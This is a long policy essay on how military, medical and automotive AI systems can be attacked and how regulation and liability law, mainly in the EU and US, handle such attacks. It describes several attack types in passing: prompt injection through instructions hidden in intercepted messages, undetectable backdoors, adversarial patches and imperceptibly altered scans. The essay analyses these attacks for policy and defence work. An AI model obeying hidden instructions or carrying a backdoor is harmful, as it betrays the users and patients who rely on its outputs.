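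Tools for researchers don't show how a deployed drone would perform. DARPA acknowledges that most demonstrations were done in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. It says the findings may not carry over to operations. In a notice quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*, DARPA said it knew of no established system for assessing deployed military AI in operational conditions.

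For the second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), DARPA asked for proposals to find, adapt and combine attack tools for a red team that would test AI in ground and air vehicles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) accepts tampering with the computer that runs the model as a valid attack, so the scope goes beyond adversarial patches. This is close to the whole-vehicle testing that car regulators lack. DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

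SABER excludes language models, which is an odd gap in 2026 because the US military has used Claude, Anthropic's language model, on classified networks. An assistant that summarises intercepted messages reads text written by the enemy, who could hide an instruction in it. In the medical experiments, a hidden instruction needed to be only one sentence long, whereas the patches that SABER's testers might build have mostly failed when viewed from the air.

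### Why civilian law leaves armies out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems in so far as anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, sells or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The word "exclusively" decides most of the difficult cases, and the Act's preamble works through them:

| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Target-recognition software sold only to armies | No |
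| Image software sold to both armies and police forces | Yes, to the product, but not to the army's use of it |
| Civilian software that an army buys and uses in operations | Not to the army's use |
| Military software that a police force later uses | Yes, and whoever puts it to the new use must make it comply |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU, has its own treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024). Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Military systems lose little protection against attacks through the defence exclusion, because the convention contains only a general duty to promote reliability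 and security and no clause on attacks like the AI Act's.

The legal argument for the EU exclusion is that the treaties leave national security to the member states, and that international law is a better framework for lethal force than a law on product safety. There are also practical concerns about secrecy, since civilian assessors generally lack security clearance and a file on a weapon's weaknesses would be a target for theft. Speed may matter more than secrecy. RAND's report compares AI with radar in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever noticed and replaced it faster. According to the report, a military would need days or weeks to devise a response and hours to send out new software. If every retrained model had to wait months for a certificate, soldiers would have to keep using a model that the enemy already knew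 how to defeat.

Critics object that armies and civilians increasingly use the same models. A border drone, a police helicopter and a reconnaissance aircraft that use the same vision model share its weaknesses, but the exclusion depends on the buyer's purpose instead of the danger. The Act doesn't define national security, so a government has some room to decide that its own system falls outside. The rule on reuse formally closes part of this gap, but an authority can enforce it only if it learns that the police have borrowed a military system, and the military may have classified the arrangement.

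The case for exempting weapons from civilian law is strong. It is much weaker for software that an army uses like any large employer, such as tools for selecting recruits or planning deliveries. Secrecy is a reason to withhold test results, but not to skip the tests. The EU could have kept a duty to test against a capable attacker and let defence ministries hold the results, at least where a company sells the same product to civilian and military buyers.

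### What applies instead

The law of armed conflict requires every state to direct attacks only at military targets. Most countries have also agreed, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but conducts such reviews as policy. These rules don't mention machine learning, but if an enemy can reliably make a weapon misidentify a bus as a tank, a reviewer has to ask whether anyone can aim it lawfully.

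#### Directive 3000.09

The main American document on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). (The department has since been renamed the Department of War.) The directive requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. It lists spoofing, decoys and enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. Testers must also retest a system after it changes, and retraining the model should count as a change.

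The directive's 2012 edition already mentioned adaptive adversaries. American weapons have therefore been explicitly required to withstand such opponents for longer than any European medical device, even though lawmakers exempt defence from civilian AI rules. But the directive shares the AI Act's main defect. It doesn't specify what the enemy is assumed to know, which attacks to test or what result is good enough.

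Senior officials must review most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 edition of the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and few waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

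Another gap, which matters more for the experiments above, is that the directive covers weapons, while the software that searches drone footage for aircraft is an intelligence tool. If a pattern hides an aircraft from that software, no weapon test would reveal the weakness. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that AI in the war in Iran already automates or advises on steps before anyone fires, which puts pressure on rules that focus on the weapon itself.

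The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new edition within 90 days and a review every year after that. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending, and proposed clearer definitions for it. Its proposals concern who selects the target, and would not settle how easily an enemy may be able to mislead the person or system selecting it.

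#### The defence authorisation act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and its provisions bind the defence department. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model theft and attacks through suppliers. Another provision ordered the department to develop a security framework for companies that supply it with AI and to include the framework in its contracts. These provisions mostly address threats to a model as software, and they are poorly suited to physical attacks, such as a pattern on an aircraft's wing meant to mislead a model.

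The act requires the department to have a policy but lets officials write and revise most of its content. For example, the department's chief information officer recently approved an instruction that a successor could change without asking Congress. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, teams that build proprietary software may use only AI services that have formal approval and meet the department's own AI cybersecurity guide. Congress can strengthen or drop its own requirements in the next year's act.

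#### The president's memorandum and allied guidance

NSPM-11 also orders standard methods for testing AI in national security, baseline security practices and, if Congress provides the money, an AI test range. The methods and practices were due by 3 October. Its definition of incident response includes adversarial attacks, so agencies are responsible for responding to them. But the memorandum gives outsiders no right to sue if an agency ignores it. It also cancelled the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject, and the next president could cancel it too.

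NATO's members agreed on principles for responsible military AI in 2021. Under one of them, reliability, members should test the safety, security and robustness of each system for its intended uses throughout its life. Members set the test methods through their own national procedures, and NATO has no authority to ground a member's drone. The American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies have also published voluntary joint advice on running AI systems securely.

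| Instrument | What it requires concerning attacks | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Weapons that commanders can aim at lawful targets, with no mention of AI | States, by treaty |
| 2026 authorisation act | A policy on threats to AI models | Congress |
| NSPM-11 | Standard test methods and baseline security | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests against adaptive adversaries | The department, which can also waive senior review |
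| NATO principles | Testing of robustness | The allies, and no one enforces them |

The most specific requirement to test a weapon against a thinking enemy is thus one that the department wrote for itself.

### The dispute over Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded that it allow all lawful uses. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares. One covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and on 27 August a federal court in California held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith doesn't fit that definition. The other covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate"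 its design or operation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 that Anthropic had manipulated Claude in this sense by training restrictions into it, whatever the company's motive. Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every contractor, and that the government was punishing its speech, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse a rehearing, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

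The courts were deciding how much influence a supplier may keep over its own model, not whether the model can withstand manipulated inputs. A version of Claude with no restrictions, and beyond Anthropic's reach, could still follow an instruction hidden in an intercepted email. On influence, NSPM-11 favors the department by requiring that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Retraining a model to resist a new attack is a material modification, so a supplier that finds a weakness has to get approval before fixing it. If approval is slow, the rule that protects the military from its supplier will also give the enemy more time to exploit the weakness.

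### Who can check the tests

Outsiders are unlikely to find out whether any of these tests took place. NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and agencies are to publish its test methods only "where appropriate". Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, observe that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI, not external regulators. Commanders know the missions best, but they also want the equipment, which an unfavourable test may delay.

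The Pentagon's independent testing office must by law report to Congress as well as to the secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to fewer than 50 people, about half its previous size. Members of the congressional defence committees can read classified results, and recent authorisation acts require the department to notify them of changes to Directive 3000.09 and of waivers. Few members can judge whether a red team chose a strong enough attack, and they can't show the results to an outside expert who could.

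In remarks reported by MeriTalk, the manager of GARD argued for more openness because cryptographers had improved their methods by letting everyone attack them. The comparison only partly works. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its safety depends on a secret key, which users can replace in seconds. A model has no such key, and RAND's attackers did well without knowing any of the model's secrets. But the argument holds for test methods. An enemy learns almost nothing from a statement that an independent team with full access to a system's weights attacked it within the past year and that the system met its target. Congress could require such statements without revealing any attack patterns.

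Secrecy can also harm civilians who use the same technology. If an army discovers a pattern that blinds a free vision model used by both enemy drones and civilian delivery vans, telling the model's developer would protect the vans but also warn the enemy. Since 2017, the United States has had a published process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies find, but officials designed it for conventional vulnerabilities, which a company can patch. It is unclear whether the process covers a weakness in a model's weights. If it doesn't, the agency that wants to use the pattern may alone decide whether to warn anyone.

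## Who pays when an attack causes harm

Fines, recalls and product reviews do not compensate people whom an attack has already injured, so they have to find somebody to sue. The attacker will usually be unknown, abroad or unable to pay, which leaves the company that made the AI system as the obvious target. Suing that company is about to become much easier in the EU. In the United States, the claim depends on state law, and the company may escape liability because the attacker committed a crime.

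### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so courts will apply both for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

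Article 4 of the directive counts software as a product. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the maker's liability. The preamble, in a text from the Council of the EU, gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The directive has no exception for vehicles, so a carmaker whose system brakes for a fake sign could face a claim before any EU rule expressly requires it to test for fake signs.

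Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished by August. Germany published its act on 27 October, and Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, adopted one two days later, according to its *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. Others are likely to be late. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria was still consulting on its draft in early November, and Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The delay matters to victims because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is written into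 national law.

### An altered scan

Suppose a German clinic buys new software in 2027 that looks for lung tumours in CT scans. An attacker on the clinic's network makes a change to one patient's scan that is too small for anyone to see, and the software reports no tumour. The doctor, who has learned to trust a clear result, glances at the scan and agrees. Another hospital finds the tumour nine months later, by which time the patient needs chemotherapy as well as surgery. She sues the software's maker.

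#### Damage and defect

The patient's claim covers the effects of the delay, since the software didn't cause the cancer. She can seek the cost of the extra treatment, lost income and, in Germany, compensation for pain and suffering. If her health insurer paid for the treatment, it can take over that part of the claim. But the directive does not cover purely financial loss, so an insurer can't use it to recover what it paid for needless surgery because a dermatologist altered a photograph. That kind of fraud is one of the more plausible attacks in medicine.

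She must also prove that the software was defective, meaning that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A court will presume a defect if she shows that the software did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act's clause on attacks would be the natural rule to cite, but it doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then she would have to rely on the general duty in medical device law to follow the state of the art in information security.

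Her lawyer then has to decide which weakness to blame. If the lawyer blames the model, the maker can answer that nearly every image classifier has adversarial examples, and that the public isn't entitled to a level of safety nobody knows how to build. That answer is strong but not conclusive, because the legal test depends on the public's expectations, not the industry's abilities. A warning in the manual can't make a defective product safe. A court could reasonably decide that if nobody can make such a model resist attack, its maker should have built other protections around it.

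The maker has a much weaker defence if the lawyer blames the software for accepting a scan without checking whether it had been altered, because digital signatures are cheap and well understood. I expect most claimants to make this argument, so liability will mostly push makers to adopt ordinary security measures rather than change the models themselves.

One successful claim could lead to many more. The preamble allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and every clinic that runs the same version of the software has the same weights.

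#### Proving that somebody attacked

The patient doesn't have to identify the attacker, but she does have to distinguish her case from an ordinary mistake. Suppose that the lung software misses 16% of tumours, the same rate as the FDA's invented screening device, and that attackers alter one in every 10,000 scans that show a tumour and always succeed. The share of missed tumours that result from an attack is then

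0.0001 ÷ (0.9999 × 0.16 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,600. A court that knows only that the software missed her tumour should assume an ordinary error, and an ordinary error within the maker's stated error rate is probably not a defect.

If the software finds the tumour in the scanner's original file but misses it in the copy it received, the patient has very good evidence of an attack. EU privacy law entitles her to a copy of her scan, but the comparison requires both files.

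Under Article 9, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose what it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. Germany has gone further, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. German courts will be able to order disclosure from outsiders to the case, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, which should include the clinic and the scanner's manufacturer. The act also sets up a protected procedure in which an expert can examine source code or training data before the opposing party sees it. An outsider that supplied the model may still withhold its own trade secrets, which would probably include the weights.

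Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Article 10 lets the patient show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain the system's inner workings. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for how difficult proof must be, which might make this route easier there. But a one in 1,600 chance of a defect doesn't make it likely, so the rule won't help much if nobody kept the files.

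The directive can't make a maker disclose evidence that it doesn't have, and its preamble treats missing logs as grounds for presuming a defect only where the law requires the logs. The AI Act will require high-risk medical devices to record events automatically from August 2028, but it doesn't specifically require them to keep each scan. A maker that keeps no scans may therefore be safer in court than one that keeps them all. Regulators could close this gap at little expense by requiring the software to store a hash of each scan as it arrives, which an expert could check against the scanner's original.

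#### Causation and the attacker's crime

If the patient proves the defect and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court will presume that the defect caused it. The maker can rebut this, for example with evidence that the tumour had already spread before the first scan. It can't reduce her compensation by blaming the attacker or the doctor who looked too hastily, because both are third parties. It can try to recover some of the money from them later under national law.

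The outcome changes if the maker supplied a security update that the clinic never installed. According to the preamble, a maker isn't liable for a missing update when installation is beyond its control. The patient would then have to sue the clinic under German negligence or contract law, and could not rely on the directive.

### What counts as undiscoverable

Article 11 excuses a maker that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Lawyers call this the development risk or "state of the art" defence. It mostly doesn't cover adversarial examples, because the test is whether anyone could have found the defect, even if nobody knew how to repair it. Researchers have known since 2013 how to find adversarial examples in neural networks. The test also uses the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, so a maker can't plead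 that its engineers hadn't read the papers.

The maker has a better argument if researchers discover the attack after the sale, but that argument may not last. Software stays within the maker's control as long as the maker can update it, and the preamble counts knowledge that becomes available during that period. If researchers published the attack in 2028 and the patient was scanned in 2029, the defence probably fails. The maker could still argue that no update would have repaired the model, which again raises the question of what the public is entitled to expect.

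The defence fits a backdoor best. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. A device maker that bought such a model could truthfully say that no query test would have exposed the backdoor. The patient could reply that an audit of the supplier might have revealed it.

The result would also depend on the country, because Article 18 lets member states drop the defence under certain conditions. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine states that keep it in some form, including Germany, while Finland's draft doesn't contain it. A Finnish patient could therefore win a backdoor case that a German patient would lose.

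### The withdrawn proposal

The directive concerns makers, so it gives a patient little help against a clinic that failed to secure its network. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, including those against users of AI systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back proposed AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everybody expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Act amendments, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

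Neither argument settles the matter for attacks. The new directive already treats software as a product, like the charger. The AI Act's fines don't go to the victim, and its clause on attacks isn't yet binding. A revived proposal would be most useful against professional users of AI, such as the clinic, whom the reported debate barely covered.

### American courts

If the clinic were in Ohio, the patient would sue under state product liability or negligence law, the details of which vary by state. Federal law may block her claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices go through the lighter 510(k) route, which usually leaves state claims open.

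The attacker's crime could then defeat her claim, because American courts often hold that a third party's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen it. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman died after somebody put cyanide into a Tylenol capsule. A federal court in New York rejected the claim against the manufacturer, holding that its tamper-resistant packaging was not defective. Makers of AI devices could argue by analogy that no model is tamper-proof.

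The analogy weakens as the attacks become better known. A company has trouble calling a crime unforeseeable when researchers have already described the attack and the FDA asks applicants to plan for hostile networks. The company's own threat model may be the best evidence against it, because a maker that listed evasion attacks and did little about them has shown that it foresaw them. Unfortunately, this gives its lawyers a reason to want fewer threats listed.

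Many states also require the injured person to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. Defended image classifiers tend to be less accurate on normal images, so a maker could argue that a hardened model is not a reasonable alternative because it would miss more tumours in the thousands of patients whose scans nobody has tampered with. As in Germany, the patient would do better to blame the missing signature check.

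She would have one advantage over her German counterpart, because American pre-trial discovery lets her lawyers demand internal emails and test results from the maker, usually without first producing evidence that her claim is plausible. Courts offer much less to people who haven't been attacked. In *Flynn v. FCA* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by owners whose Jeeps had the weakness that researchers exploited in 2015, because the owners hadn't shown that the weakness had injured them.

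#### The False Claims Act

The federal government can act even when no one has been injured. The False Claims Act makes companies liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties, if they knowingly submit false claims for payment. Employees who know about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines with cybersecurity vulnerabilities, had no adequate security programme, and falsely represented that its software met cybersecurity standards. A former employee brought the case and received $1.9 million. The department said the claims were false whether or not anybody had broken into a machine. Illumina settled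 without a court finding it liable.

The case concerned conventional software security, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that falsely tells a veterans' hospital it has tested its model against evasion. It couldn't apply to a company that promised nothing, because the law punishes false statements rather than weak models. The settlement pays the government and the whistleblower, so an injured patient would still need a separate claim.

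### Insurance

A maker's ordinary insurance may not pay for a patient's injury. Cyber policies mainly cover costs such as restoring data and lost business, and they commonly exclude bodily injury. General liability policies do cover bodily injury, but insurers have been adding exclusions for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

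The Verisk clauses shouldn't affect the lung software, because a classifier that outputs "tumour" or "no tumour" doesn't generate content. They could affect a chatbot that recommends a dangerous drug because of a hidden instruction. So the exclusions apply to the products that were easiest to attack in the prompt injection experiments.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re, for example, has insured AI providers since 2018 against their systems performing worse than promised. Whether such a policy pays after an attack depends on its wording, and insurers have little basis for pricing the risk when nobody has documented an attack on a patient's treatment. They could still ask for an evasion test before selling a policy, as property insurers ask about sprinklers. That would give makers a reason to run the test even where no regulator requires it.

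### How much incentive is left

Liability puts the cost of an attack on the company that can usually see the model's weights and choose its protections. In the EU, an attacker's crime doesn't reduce the maker's liability, which gives makers a stronger incentive to protect their models than they have in most American states.

A maker pays only when a victim can prove a case. Suppose an attack does €500,000 of harm to each victim, and one victim in twenty can prove what happened. The maker expects to pay €25,000 per victim, so it would save money by refusing a protection that cost €40,000 for each injury prevented, even though each injury does €500,000 of harm. If stored hashes let half the victims prove their cases, the expected payment would rise to €250,000 and the maker would buy the protection.

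Raising the damages twentyfold would correct the incentive in theory, but a few provable cases could then bankrupt a small company, and EU product liability law compensates victims but doesn't punish makers. Better records are more practical. For victims who still can't recover damages from anyone, Article 8 lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably ones not funded with public money. The German parliament has asked its government to examine a privately financed fund to safeguard product liability claims, though the request isn't binding.

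## Proposals that join engineering, ethics and law

When a court decides who pays for an attack, it also decides how much risk the maker should have left in the product. The maker faced the same question before the sale, and its engineers could answer only part of it. For example, they can attack a lung-scan model 1,000 times under stated conditions and report that 30 attacks succeeded.

Whether 3% is good enough depends on things they did not measure. One is whether the test resembled a plausible attack, which people who study criminals and hostile states are better placed to judge. Another is who gets hurt. If retraining cut the 3% to 1% but made the software miss a few more tumours in ordinary scans, somebody would have to weigh the patients an attacker might harm against the patients whose tumours would be missed, and no experiment can settle that. Some risk will remain, and the law determines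 whether the maker, the hospital or the patient bears it.

These judgements also affect the measurement. In Talluri's tests, nine of ten image classifiers would have met a 50% pass mark under one choice of attacks, and none under another. An engineer who alone chooses the attacks is therefore making a policy decision, perhaps without noticing. This is the main argument for involving other professions. Proposals for doing so differ in which professions they include and what each may decide.

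### The Georgetown and Stanford workshop

In July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and a cyber policy programme at Stanford University invited company security staff, attack researchers, lawyers and government officials to a workshop. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) sets out eleven recommendations that most participants supported. Its 17 authors included a Microsoft security researcher, a professor of jurisprudence and a geneticist who studies civil liberties.

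Flaws in AI models differ from ordinary software bugs. They are hard to repair, but they can also disappear without anyone fixing them, because some companies keep retraining their models on new data. A flaw may also exist in one customer's copy of a model but not in another's. It is also hard to decide what counts as an attack. Some people wear sunglasses to make it harder for a face-recognition camera to identify them. Whether the camera's owner should treat that as an attack or as the wearer's right depends on what the camera is for, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

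The recommendations give different people different jobs:

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Companies that build or use AI | Manage security from design to retirement, share reports of attacks, and tell people when a model is making high-risk decisions about them |
| Attack researchers | Work with security staff on realistic attacks, and consult bias researchers and affected communities |
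| Cybersecurity staff | Extend their existing methods of tracking, scoring and disclosing flaws to AI |
| Government agencies | Explain how their existing powers cover AI security, fund open-source security tools, and provide test beds or enable audits |
| Lawmakers | Leave anti-hacking law alone for now |

Security researchers have reason to consult researchers who study bias in AI. Biased models and models vulnerable to adversarial attacks both fail because of their training data and design choices, not a faulty line of code, and bias researchers have long studied how those choices end up harming people. Musser and colleagues report that, by some counts, research on adversarial attacks made up less than 1% of academic AI research, and that much of it assumed an attacker who could edit individual pixels.

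The advice on anti-hacking law reflects a problem with the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Many of the act's provisions apply only to unauthorised access to a computer, and somebody who puts a sticker on a road sign has not accessed one. The workshop's lawyers feared that a new crime of "AI hacking" would cover too much, and thought other laws probably already prohibited malicious attacks. For instance, altering a stop sign to cause a crash is a crime whether or not a neural network is involved.

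All this is expert opinion, and not every author endorsed every recommendation. Dempsey (2023), in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, recalls asking the workshop participants if the danger was only theoretical. Everyone from industry and government said it was real, though some added that digital systems had so many other weaknesses that attackers were not yet targeting the AI first. The workshop met before the term "prompt injection" existed, so its view of which attacks were realistic is partly out of date.

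### Britain's code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses the first recommendation, to manage security throughout a system's life, with 13 voluntary principles. The government took the code to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, and ETSI's first version expanded the principles into 72 provisions (ETSI, 2025). ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) made them a full European standard that December. It is separate from prEN 18282, the draft standard that would support the EU AI Act.

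The standard assigns each principle to one or more roles. If a hospital buys lung-scan software, the company that built it is the developer, the hospital is the system operator and the radiologist is an end-user. The developer has to design the software to withstand adversarial attacks, test it, and publish hashes so the hospital can check that nobody has swapped the model's files. The hospital has to run its own tests, with the developer's help, before using the software, and it has to keep logs.

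If the developer finds a threat it can't remove, such as adversarial examples, it must tell the hospital. The hospital then has to include the threat in its own planning and tell the radiologists. This is the standard's best feature, because some weaknesses can't be fixed, and a radiologist who knows that an altered scan can fool the software has a reason to examine the scan carefully.

Some of the other provisions are weaker. Like Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the standard sets no test or threshold for withstanding an attack. It recommends independent testers but does not require them. The hospital chooses its safeguards based partly on their cost and its "corporate risk tolerance", although the patient bears much of the risk.

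The ETSI standard barely covers patients. A patient isn't an end-user, because she doesn't use the software. The remaining category is "affected entities", which ETSI defines as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect. Read literally, that excludes a patient whose tumour the software missed. The "not" is probably a drafting error, but it was carried over from the British code into the European standard. Even if the definition covered her, the main benefit would be a recommendation that companies support affected entities after an incident.

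The British government consulted on the code before publishing it. The *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, from the responsible department, DSIT, reports 123 responses, 80% of which supported the plan. Most came from organisations, including industry associations, so the figure shows that the code was acceptable to those who would have to follow it, but not that it prevents attacks.

### NIST's cybersecurity profile

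NIST has more literally followed the advice to extend existing methods. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft supplement that adds AI to each function. A hospital that already uses the framework would add its models, prompts and training data to the list of things it protects. The draft also covers the use of AI for defence and for criminal attacks.

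One aim of the profile is to get AI staff and security staff talking to each other. It gives less attention to ethics and law because considerations beyond cybersecurity are outside its scope, and a separate NIST framework covers the responsible use of AI in general. But the hardest decisions involve both security and responsible use. Musser and colleagues knew of no established process for trading off security against accuracy, and a security team that worked only from the profile would have little reason to create one.

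The profile is also slow in coming. Comments closed in January 2026. At a workshop that month, participants raised problems of governance and asked for consistent terms and worked examples, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. In mid-November the web page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still described the project as reviewing comments. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", hence the new initials.)

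Although the profile is voluntary, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark for reasonable security. If they do, its limits will matter more, because a company could cite it as proof of care without having asked who would bear the remaining risk.

The proposal that companies share reports of attacks has made less progress. Musser and colleagues found that companies rarely told one another about attacks and called for a trusted forum where they could. In November 2026, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST planned to update its guidance on responding to incidents and to examine what information organisations need to share about AI. More than 400 people joined the workshop behind that plan. The call for government test beds has made about as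 much progress. The White House memorandum of June 2026 orders one for national security, if Congress funds it.

### The medical regulators' principle

Medical device regulators have explicitly endorsed multidisciplinary work. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists ten guiding principles, one of which is to use multidisciplinary expertise throughout a product's life. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, describe the ten as practically identical to those that American, British and Canadian regulators published in 2021.

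The earlier consultation draft, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2024), recommends involving experts from several fields because they understand the setting, help to define the intended use, and make the device safer and more effective. The next principle covers security, software engineering and device design. A company could therefore satisfy the principle on expertise by inviting clinicians, without consulting anyone who would consider how the device might be attacked.

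Clinicians can contribute to security, though, if asked. An engineer imagining an attack on a skin-cancer model will probably think of a hacker, while a doctor may think of a colleague who bills for unnecessary surgery, the scheme that Finlayson's team described. Surgeons also know how crowded their screens are, and so how easily a false label could be mistaken for another readout.

IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) links each of the ten principles to steps in a product's life. The framework is the obvious place to require clinicians and security staff to write the threat model together.

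### Mandatory tests and explicit liability

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, go much further. They reviewed 32 studies of attacks that change a single pixel of an image, and they end with a plan for regulating adversarial attacks in general:

- Makers of high-risk systems would have to test them against attacks and document the results.
- They would report serious incidents to an authority within 72 hours, and register significant weaknesses in a public database like the one for software flaws.
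- Researchers who disclosed weaknesses responsibly would get legal protection.
- Vendors and integrators would be liable if they had tested or protected a system too little.
- Deliberate attackers would face clear criminal and civil penalties.

One-pixel attacks are a weak basis for a plan this large, as Morshed and colleagues partly concede. Most studies of these attacks used tiny images, such as those in CIFAR-10, where one pixel is about a thousandth of the image. In the larger images that many medical models process, one pixel is about one fifty-thousandth. Compressing or resizing an image can undo the attack, and so can camera noise. But the plan doesn't depend on one-pixel attacks, and most of it would apply equally to adversarial stickers or poisoned data.

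Its most useful idea is to match the test to the way a product receives its inputs. A cloud service that reads scans takes in files, so its maker should show that it can withstand altered files. A car takes in camera images, so its maker should also test it against objects that somebody could print and put up. Vendors would not be liable merely because a model fails a theoretical attack that poses no credible threat. Regulators could use this rule to describe the attacker, which Article 15(5) does not do.

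The liability proposal is harder to assess, because somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. If a maker is liable only for testing too little, it has a reason to run the weakest test that a court will accept. In the EU, such a rule would give victims less protection than they will soon have, since the new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. It would help victims more in the United States, where they often have to prove negligence.

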